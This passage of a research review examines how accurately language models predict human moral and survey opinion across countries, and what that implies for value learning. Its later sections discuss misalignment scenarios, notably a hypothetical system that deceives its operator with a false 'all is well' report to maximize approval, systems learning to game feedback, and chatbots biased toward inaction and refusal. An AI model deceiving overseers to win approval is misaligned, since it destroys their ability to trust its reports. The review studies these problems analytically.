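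*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models were similarly decisive when choosing which of two patients should receive a single kidney. People and models made the choice based on each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

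When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, but models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in a Penn State article (Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?*, 2026) that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the choice. If so, a model that never flips one may fail to capture people's reluctance to decide as well as their uncertainty about the answer.

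Models differed from people in their choices as well as their decisiveness. In another set of cases, they agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often favoured the patient fewer people chose when the considerations conflicted. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent on the waiting list. These, too, were the models' own judgments, not predictions of what the public would choose.

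Training on human choices closed part of the gap. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. Training raised the models' accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree, a simple statistical model with no language training, reached 78% when trained on the same decisions, so what the language models had already learned about morality gave them no advantage here.

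Size made little difference in the one model family with two sizes. After training, Gemma 3 scored 69% with 4 billion parameters and 72% with 27 billion. When people could also flip a coin, the scores were 57% and 56%. The trained models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

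## Whether larger models improve equally for every population

Nearly all the gaps described so far are gaps in accuracy, meaning that one model predicts some populations better than others. A gap in improvement exists when moving from a smaller model to a larger one improves prediction more for some populations than for others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports another gap in accuracy. On 259 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), models matched opinion well in a few countries and poorly in most. That result does not show whether the gap between these countries narrows or widens as models get larger.

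Whether a larger model improves equally for every population can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose a larger model cuts the prediction error from 0.4 to 0.2 for group A and from 0.8 to 0.6 for group B. The error falls by 0.2 for both groups, but that is a 50% reduction for A and a 25% reduction for B. B's error also goes from twice A's to three times A's.

If every tenfold increase in size multiplies each group's error by the same factor again, as under a power law, the next model has errors of 0.1 and 0.45:

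| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Ten times as large | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| A hundred times as large | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.5 |

A researcher could use the last two rows to report either that the gap is widening or that it is closing. For someone using the predictions, the errors themselves may matter more than either comparison. If errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable, all three models are good enough for group A, but only the largest is good enough for group B.

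### Few studies vary both size and population

Testing whether larger models improve equally for every population requires at least two models of different sizes and separate results for at least two populations. Most studies of moral and social opinion lack one or the other. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It trained seven open models on WVS answers from some countries and tested them on answers from other countries. The table compares it with the main studies from earlier sections.

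| Study | Models | Populations | Size varied? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* | 75 configurations | One worldwide average | Yes | Larger models are closer to the average |
| Hu and colleagues | 45 | Over 130 countries, pooled in the size trend | Yes | Larger models predict distributions better |
| Strimling and colleagues | GPT-4 | 63 countries | No | Higher correlations in richer countries |
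| Eriksson and colleagues | 4 | 90 societies | No | Smaller errors in more developed societies |
| Zewail and colleagues | Several GPT versions and others | 48 countries | No | Larger errors outside the West |
| Ramezani and Xu | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 55 countries, by region | Yes, but training differed too | Higher accuracy in the West |
| Münker | Three pairs | 19 populations | Yes | Error fell in one family and rose in two |
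| Farid and colleagues | 13 | Speakers of six languages | Yes | Gains differ by family and language |
| Cao and colleagues | 7 | 65 countries | Yes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters | No clear size trend |

A pooled trend like those in the first two rows can hide a group for which predictions improve little or not at all. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) made this objection to scaling laws in general, and added that the people who choose the test also choose whose values define good performance.

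Only the last four studies test models of different sizes on separate populations, and their results don't agree. In Münker's results, larger size clearly helped in only one model family, Mistral, where the error fell by 85% for the five African countries and by 81% for the five European ones. The low scores that Farid and colleagues found in Hindi and Arabic may be partly due to models that failed to do the task at all.

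Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of improvement across populations, although the study was not designed to measure it. They trained two Vicuna models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the same survey data. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the survey. On questions held out of training, the larger model's error was 9% lower for the 46 training countries (0.079 compared with 0.087) and 8% lower for eight African countries that were not in the training data (0.084 compared with 0.091). These gains are nearly equal, but the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one.

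The results were different for their Qwen models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. After survey training, the largest model's error was 15% lower than the smallest's for the training countries and 5% lower for the African ones. Before survey training, it was 5% higher for the training countries and 27% lower for the African ones. These results are too mixed to support a general rule about which group benefits more from larger models.

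### Lower correlations can come from similar countries

Some gaps in accuracy may be smaller than they look, because a correlation depends on how much countries differ as well as on how large the errors are. Suppose a model's predictions equal the true scores plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true scores have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between predictions and truth is:

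r = σ / √(σ² + 1)

Among countries whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2, this gives 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. Among countries with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. The model's typical error is the same in both groups, about 0.8 points if the noise follows a bell curve. The second figure is lower because the countries in that group have more similar true scores, so the same noise obscures more of the differences between them.

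This could explain part of the income gap that Strimling and colleagues found. On sexual and family issues, GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.77 with the survey among richer countries and 0.58 among poorer ones. According to the formula, errors of equal size would produce both figures if opinion varied 1.7 times as widely among the richer countries. That is plausible, since the richer group ranges from middle-income countries to the wealthiest in the world.

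Random noise doesn't explain the result for violence and dishonesty, where the correlation among poorer countries was −0.16. Noise weakens a correlation but reverses it only by chance, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues reported average correlations between model and survey scores of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. If the models' errors were equally large in both groups, survey scores would have to vary about 1.9 times as widely in the West to produce that gap. The correlations pool issues as well as countries, so a public that accepts divorce but condemns theft adds more to the spread than one that condemns both. Some of the gap may well come from such differences in spread.

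Absolute errors avoid this problem, and they do show some gaps between populations. Eriksson and colleagues first removed any tendency of the model to rate everything too high or too low in each society. GPT-5's remaining average error ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies. The four models' errors correlated with the Human Development Index at −0.52 to −0.77, so predictions were clearly better for more developed societies.

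However, most of that association disappears after adjusting for how typical a society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary. The variation matters because these models exaggerate the differences between scenarios, so they overshoot most where the real ratings are close together.

Zewail's team also found larger errors in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Münker, however, found slightly smaller average absolute errors for African countries than for European ones. When Dillion and colleagues had a Llama model estimate national averages on family life, its smallest squared errors among 32 countries were for India and South Africa. Studies often find that models are more accurate for Western populations, but this depends on the task and the measure.

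### Which gaps close in general language tasks

Researchers have measured gaps in improvement more carefully for language in general than for moral opinion. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models from scratch, 85 on each of three text collections. The largest training runs used a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. The team then tracked the ratio between a group's error and that of a reference group:

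ratio = γ × F^Δβ

F is the amount of computation, γ sets the initial disparity, and Δβ is the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement. A positive Δβ means the ratio grows. The invented case above uses size in place of computation. Its ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in size, so Δβ is log₁₀ 1.5, or about 0.18.

Gaps between academic subjects shrank as models grew. On a standard set of exam questions, the smallest models trained on openly licensed text did 29% worse on the humanities than on science and mathematics, and 16% worse on the social sciences. At the largest scale, performance on both was within 5% of that on science and mathematics. The humanities gap also narrowed for models trained on the two collections of web text, from 21% to 12% in one and from 21% to 4% in the other.

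Regional varieties of English did not converge in this way. Held and colleagues tested how well the models predicted written texts from different countries. Larger models predicted every variety better, but the relative gap with American English did not always shrink. For each tenfold increase in computation, it narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. With the openly licensed text, Nigeria and Singapore started within a percentage point of each other, but at the largest scale Singapore was about 2% behind American English and Nigeria about 5%.

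These effects are small. If the trend continued, a thousandfold increase in computation would widen Nigeria's relative gap by 1 to 2.5%, while the absolute error kept falling.

The team also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Enlarging the model with the text held fixed shifted the gaps much as before. Giving a model of fixed size more text improved results for all the varieties together and left the gaps almost unchanged. So in this test, the uneven improvement came from model size.

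It is unclear whether models learn moral opinion more as they learn an academic subject or as they learn a dialect. A model could learn what Nigerians think of divorce from surveys and scholarship, much as it learns history, and then a larger model might catch up. If it has to learn from how Nigerians write, the dialect results are the better guide. Those results also come from models that were far smaller than those in most of the moral studies and had no instruction tuning.

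### Training text, instruction tuning and survey quality

The amount of text from a population is the most natural explanation for uneven improvement, and the dialect results support it. Across ten varieties of English, Held and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 between how quickly models improved on a variety with scale and the number of English speakers online in the variety's country when the texts were collected. But that number was not clearly related to how well small models performed on a variety.

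*Representation Matters* (2021) gives a way to think about this. It models a group's error as the sum of three terms:

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number from everyone, and δ is error that no amount of data removes. If the first term is large, examples from other people do little to improve predictions for the group. If the second is large, the group benefits from everyone's data. In one image dataset, almost all the improvement came from a group's own examples, while in data from the book site Goodreads, the total number of examples mattered more. Nobody has fitted such a formula to moral predictions by country, so we don't know how much text from Canada helps a model predict Kenyans' moral judgments.

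More text from a country may also not be enough to improve predictions for its people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared models from American, Polish and Chinese developers on 63 demographic groups in those three countries. No model showed an advantage for its home country. The largest error for any model and country came from the Chinese model, a Qwen with 4 billion parameters, on the Chinese population. It was the smallest of the three models, but its size can't explain why it did worse on China than on Poland or the United States.

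Instruction tuning is another candidate. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one 70-billion-parameter model through successive stages of training, so size stayed constant. At each stage, the model predicted how individual people in 12 countries had answered six WVS questions, using a description of about 60 words covering each person's age, sex, religion and general outlook. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the predicted answers vary as much as the real ones.

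| Training stage | Exact matches | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap appeared with instruction tuning and remained through the later stages. Ziaei also found a gap of at least 0.20 in every other tuned model except the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, where it was at most 0.08.

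The untuned model's evenness across the two groups is weak evidence of skill, because random answers would also vary widely in both. The model was right slightly less often than a rule that always gives each question's most common answer, which is right 52.6% of the time. For most of the tuned models, the average size of the errors was similar in WEIRD countries and elsewhere. The evidence therefore links instruction tuning much more strongly to a loss of variety outside the West than to larger errors there.

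Tuning also complicates comparisons of model size. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models with more than about 10 billion parameters predicted distributions better than their untuned versions, while smaller models tended to do worse after tuning. Larger assistants may therefore predict better partly because they gain more from tuning.

Poor survey data could make a model look worse in some countries than it is. Random noise seems to be a minor factor. In the 90-society study, averages were somewhat noisier in less developed societies, but after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlations between error and development hardly changed, ranging from −0.49 to −0.76. That adjustment can't correct for unrepresentative samples or for questions that people in different countries understand differently.

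Missing questions also affect the country averages. One of Ziaei's six questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A version of the model that Ziaei trained further on survey answers predicted "never" for all 1,544 people, so its predictions had a spread of zero. Kenyans' actual answers averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale and varied widely. Interviewers did not ask this question in Great Britain, so the British figure of 0.87 averages five questions instead of six. Including a zero for the missing question would lower it to about 0.73.

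### Training models on survey answers

If the trouble is missing information, survey data should help, as it did when Ramezani and Xu trained a small GPT-2. The harder test is whether the gains reach countries and questions that the model never saw. Cao and colleagues trained their models on 150 questions in 46 countries to predict the share of people choosing each answer. They held out eight African countries, 11 countries with middling national incomes (two of them also in the African group) and a block of later questions. As a control, they swapped the country named in each test prompt for a random one. These are the errors for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

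| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 training countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

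The gains extended to the held-out countries. On new questions, the error fell by 44% for the training countries, 37% for the held-out African countries and 52% for the held-out middle-income countries.

The last column makes this much less encouraging, because about four fifths of the improvement on familiar questions, and over 90% on new ones, remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how people in general distribute their answers to survey questions, and little about particular countries such as Ethiopia or Peru. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the country's name mattered more after training, when naming the wrong one raised the average error by 0.009, compared with 0.003 before. But both effects are small beside the total gain of 0.069. The trained models also still made countries look more alike than they are.

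These results also don't directly concern morality, because the team used the WVS questions on religious and ethical values to check the models during development and reported tests on other subjects. The training also improved predictions on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes. The Llama model's rate of picking a country's most common answer on that survey rose from 47% to 56% in ten of the training countries, and from 45% to 57% in the middle-income group.

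Results within the United States are also good. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports training four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the answers of American demographic groups. The distance between predicted and actual answers was 32 to 46% smaller than with the best alternative methods on unseen topics, and 39 to 42% smaller on a survey from another organization. These results are evidence that the improvement transfers to new questions and surveys, but they don't test whether it transfers to other countries.

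Ziaei tested new questions but the same 12 countries. Training on 15 WVS questions raised the 70-billion-parameter model's exact matches on the six others from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the spread of its answers fell further, to 0.76 of the human spread in WEIRD countries and 0.33 elsewhere. The ratio was lowest in Nigeria, at 0.11, where the model gave nearly identical answers for all 660 people. It still matched Nigerians' answers more often (60.9%) than Americans' (53.1%).

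Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. The model's predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that, so the model missed differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

Czolgowski and Iyasele took a more targeted approach, training each model on data from the five groups it predicted worst, with fewer than 1,200 examples. For the Polish model, Bielik, the error fell by 16.8%, and predictions improved for all five groups. Before the training, Bielik's five worst-predicted groups were American. Afterwards, they were all groups of older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. But when predictions for five groups improve,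 other groups are likely to become the worst predicted, so this change alone doesn't show that predictions for older Chinese people got worse.

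## What accurate prediction shows about value learning

Some researchers take language models' success at moral questions as evidence that value learning is easier than AI safety researchers once expected. Critics agree that capable models can predict what people value, but say this was never the hard part. The studies of prediction are relevant to only some of the claims in this debate.

### The earlier worry

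*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explained why it seemed hard to give a highly intelligent machine good goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed many of the arguments at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked. If the machine's only goal is to cure cancer, nothing rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Programmers could forbid these, but the machine would still search for the best-scoring plan, which could be another harmful one that nobody had thought to forbid.

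Alternatively, the machine could learn what is valuable from labelled examples, but the examples may leave out something too obvious for anyone to mention. If happy people are labelled good and suffering people bad, a simple rule could fit all the data: human-shaped things that act happy are valuable. A machine following this rule might build cheap robots that imitate happiness. Soares also considered a machine that models its operator to work out the operator's preferences, but he expected this to be difficult because people's preferences are complex and often contradictory.

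He added that a machine could work out exactly what its designers intended and still not pursue it. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

### The optimistic claim

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made a large part of this problem look easier. The claim concerns value identification, MIRI's term for having a function that rates how good any outcome is. The function must be accurate and people must be able to consult it, so a machine that understood human values but lied or stayed silent would not provide one. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He concluded that developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

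Barnett compared this with MIRI's older examples. In one, someone who wants to save their mother's life wishes for her to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. Language models seldom misread requests like this. When Barnett restated his argument a year later, he put more weight on the point that models usually do what the user meant, whereas many people around 2015 had expected a general AI system to follow a badly worded goal literally.

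*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) had already suggested that training for prediction might help a neural network learn human values. Because neural networks can't track every detail, they often develop a simple internal representation of a concept such as "tree", which sums up what matters about a tree for predicting other things. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values at about 70%. Later training could then use that representation instead of building one from scratch. Wentworth also noted that a system could predict accurately without such a representation. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything that person said about right and wrong, but nobody could find the person's values in it.

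He was much less hopeful about the later training. Any feedback people give is an imperfect substitute for their values, and a system might learn to predict the feedback instead. He gave the later training only a 10–20% chance of producing a system that pursues human values, even if the simple representation existed. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his own figure of about 10% for the whole path. Wentworth has since said that he meant a simple representation of the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and that he is agnostic about whether values themselves have one.

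### Replies from MIRI

Barnett wrote that he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand them. His critics still thought he had missed their argument. In a 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the essay with the burning building, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are. This complexity matters because developers have to get all of it into a system's goals, which is a separate and harder task than getting it into the system's predictions. In a passage Barnett quotes, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had similarly argued that programmers choose an early system's goals while their own understanding is imperfect, and that the system keeps pursuing those goals after it becomes intelligent enough to understand human values fully.

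Soares replied that a model's ability to answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not provide a goal that a very powerful system could safely pursue to the limit. A model might recommend calling an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre, yet be unable to identify which distant futures are worth creating. Barnett asked him to predict something that people could do but upcoming models could not. Soares suggested asking a model trained only on text from before 1990 what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to propose an indirect goal, such as working out what people would want after much more thought.

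Another reply in the same discussion argues that as a model's picture of the world improves, every concept in it becomes easier to pick out as a goal, including goals that nobody wants the system to have. The outcome of training depends on how easy the right goal is to reach compared with the wrong ones, and better prediction doesn't necessarily change that.

Part of the dispute is over what "human values" means. Barnett mostly means the judgments people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers often mean what people would endorse after long, well-informed reflection. Surveys measure the judgments people give, so even a perfect correlation with survey answers could not settle a claim about what people would endorse on reflection.

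More recent writers have the same disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, questions a premise of that argument. Developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models plausibly acquire human-like concepts of honesty and harmlessness very early, though Carlsmith accepts that a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that the pessimists' case can't be tested. On the pessimists' side, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong took jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its trained restrictions, as evidence against Wentworth's hopeful path.

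### Whether the information is there and can be drawn out

Accurate prediction makes value learning easier only if the model contains information about people's judgments and developers can extract it. The information must cover the people the AI system affects, and their judgments must reflect what they value. The system must also act on those judgments.

The survey evidence supports the claim about information for broad averages, such as which acts Americans condemn. It is much weaker for differences between societies and between people in the same country. Accuracy improves slowly with model size on moral dilemmas, and few studies show whether it improves for every population. Barnett's standard is an average person's judgment, but it doesn't specify the population, so a model could match the average American and still predict poorly what Moroccans would accept.

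Getting the information out of a model is harder than Barnett's description of simply asking suggests. Oh and Demberg reversed many models' verdicts by relabelling the options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) traces some of this instability to its sources, using 1.35 million trials across ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. A "yes" combines a verdict, a particular word and a position among the printed options. Huang varied the three separately, for example by asking whether the model approved or opposed, printing "no" before "yes", and replacing both words with neutral labels.

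Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always choosing "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this, and its position as the second option accounted for −0.21. The model had almost no preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also run without reasoning, was nearly unbiased on the usual test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it leaned strongly toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed (0.42, where 1 means always agreeing). A developer who checked only for a preference between "yes" and "no" would have missed this bias and wrongly approved GPT-5.6-Luna over Claude Sonnet 4.5.

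Better methods recovered a fairly stable judgment. Huang had each model rate the options in each dilemma on numerical scales, with 24 variations in wording and format. In a separate test, the models wrote their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. The two sets of results typically correlated at 0.87, so models have consistent moral leanings that a single yes-or-no question can miss. Newer and larger models did not have consistently smaller biases, which counts against the idea that capability alone makes the information easier to extract. These were the models' own judgments, though, and their predictions of people's judgments might be more or less stable.

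### Judgments can reflect habits and errors

Even a perfect record of what people say may not show what they value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. If a smoker who wants to quit asked for a cigarette, a system that followed the instruction would work against the preference the smoker would like to have.

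*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes a related objection to systems that learn by imitating people. How people behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave, and a system that imitated them would copy their wrongdoing too. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider a more radical argument, made by some philosophers, that evolution favored moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those beliefs were true. If these philosophers are right, people may have to revise many of their present moral judgments, and a model that predicted those judgments perfectly would have learned a poor target for alignment.

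Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, is a practical example. An accurate model of public opinion has to include this tendency. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will want to remove it as an error, while someone who believes in a special duty not to cause harm will see it as part of what people value. Survey data can measure how strong the tendency is, but can't show who is right. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) argues that developers who try to correct such biases have to decide which ones a model should keep, and considers keeping those that serve people well in practice. For moral judgments, though, deciding what serves people well already requires a view about values.

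### Models prefer inaction and lean toward "no"

A system could also predict people's judgments but recommend something else. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the decisions and advice of several models with people's decisions. Its first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

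The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to these models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether residents should save water in a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than people.

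The models' altruism depended partly on whether helping required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. In such cases, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, and their entire lead over people would come from cases where helping required no action.

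A second study, with 474 people, found that most models were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. The third study presented 491 people with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers caused by wording averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

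*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) independently found the same lean toward "no". Replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" in English questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Huang's results show that some newer models lean toward "yes", so the lean toward "no" is not a fixed property of language models.

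### Evidence that chatbot training is responsible

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, Centaur, had further training on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases toward inaction and "no". All three started from the same kind of pretrained model, so the difference is hard to attribute to size or the original training text. This suggests that the biases arise when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

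Maximilian Maier told Dolan that the cause may be the usual way of tuning chatbots, in which people rate how good a response seems. A rater who sees one cautious answer has no reason to object to it, because the fault shows only when someone compares it with the model's answer to the reversed question. If Maier is right, training meant to make a model act well by human standards moved its advice further from people's own decisions.

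This result comes from one family of models, and other evidence complicates the explanation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a causal experiment to separate the effects of the two training stages on cognitive biases in general. It found that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. The moral biases may be an exception, or the pretrained Llama may have had a weak tendency that chatbot training made visible.

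Larger models seem less prone to the bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 scenarios, each written in two versions. In one version of a scenario about a badly injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Someone who favours putting the deer down should say "yes" to telling him and "no" to stopping him. Saying "no" both times leaves the outcome as it would have been without you.

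| Model family | "No" to both versions, smaller to larger | Consistent preference, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 49% to 11% | 46% to 84% |
| Gemma 3, 12 to 27 billion | 55% to 30% | 44% to 66% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 to 27 billion | 27% to 17% | 64% to 82% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% |

The improvement is large, and both models in each pair belong to the same version. The smaller Llama and Gemma models were less consistent than coin flips. But inaction always meant answering "no" in this test, so the results can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Consistency also doesn't measure agreement with people, since a model that always spared the deer would be as consistent as one that never did. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. On the scenarios they left out, the models answered "no" twice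 less often (about 12% of the time on average, compared with 30% on the chosen ones).

Prompts that encouraged models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but in some cases they led models to favour action in both versions instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, 6%, but answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time.

*Leading models take chilling tradeoffs* (2025) describes a test that is closer to action than giving advice is. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and other models 2,440 role-play scenarios with two options each. In one, a model working for an agricultural company decided whether to adopt new harvesting methods. The leading models struggled with such choices, although models of their generation predict average American judgments well.

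In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett reads models' behaviour more favourably. He grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training to behave well has generalized, as training often does. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. The chatbot biases only partly fit his view. Tuning clearly changes what models recommend, as he would expect, but it also changed their recommendations in ways nobody intended.

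### Choosing by predicted approval

Prediction errors become more harmful when a system uses its predictions to choose between plans. Suppose a system considers 100 plans, predicts how much people would approve of each, and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Suppose also that people would approve of all 100 equally, and that the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

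The prediction for the chosen plan, however, is too high on average, because a plan ranks first by having a large error in its favour. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction is therefore too high by about 2.51 × 0.5 ≈ 1.25 points. If they have a standard deviation of 1.0, it is too high by about 2.5 points. The overestimate shrinks in proportion to the errors and disappears only if the predictor is perfect.

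Real plans differ in quality, which makes the outcome better. The next table adds a case in which people's true approval also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0:

| True approval of the plans | Standard deviation of errors | Predicted approval of chosen plan | True approval of chosen plan | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| All equal | 1.0 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
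| Varies | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Varies | 1.0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

When plans vary, choosing by prediction works well in both cases, since a random plan would average 0 points and a perfect predictor would find one worth 2.51. This supports the optimists' view that a better predictor chooses better plans. But a group whose approval the system predicts with errors of 1.0 loses 0.74 points compared with perfect prediction, while a group with errors of 0.5 loses only 0.27.

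The difference can be larger when one choice affects both groups. Suppose the 100 plans are equally good for everyone, and the system picks the one with the highest average of the two groups' predicted approval. It overestimates approval of that plan by 0.56 points for the well-predicted group and 2.24 for the other. The second group's errors are twice as large, but its overestimate is four times as large because its errors also have more influence on which plan the system picks. Giving the second group very little weight would reduce that influence and shrink the overestimate, but the group's real preferences would hardly count either.

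A more capable system may also consider more plans, so the plan it chooses can be as overrated as before even if its predictions improve. With 10,000 equally good plans instead of 100, the highest error is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the chosen plan is overrated by 1.93 points instead of 1.25. Errors would have to be 35% smaller to bring this back to 1.25. If errors shrank with model size as slowly as distances from human choices did in the Moral Machine studies, that would take a model about 70 times as large.

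The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model overestimates approval for a whole class of plans, someone who always chooses the plan with the highest predicted approval will keep choosing from that class.

Approval can also be the wrong thing to maximize. Soares describes an operator with a friend who must go into hiding. A system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who believed the report might approve more of the second plan. A system that predicted approval perfectly and maximized it would then choose that plan, although most people would reject it if they knew the facts.

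### Whose judgments should count

Predicting each group's judgments separately would prevent a model from presenting the majority's view as everyone's, but it would not settle what to do when the groups disagree. Suppose a model predicts without error that 70% of a town would rate plan X at 8 out of 10 and the other 30% would rate it at 3, while everyone would rate plan Y at 6. Averaged over residents, X scores 6.5 and Y scores 6. Averaged over the two groups, X scores only 5.5, so Y is preferred. A rule that protects the least satisfied residents also favours Y.

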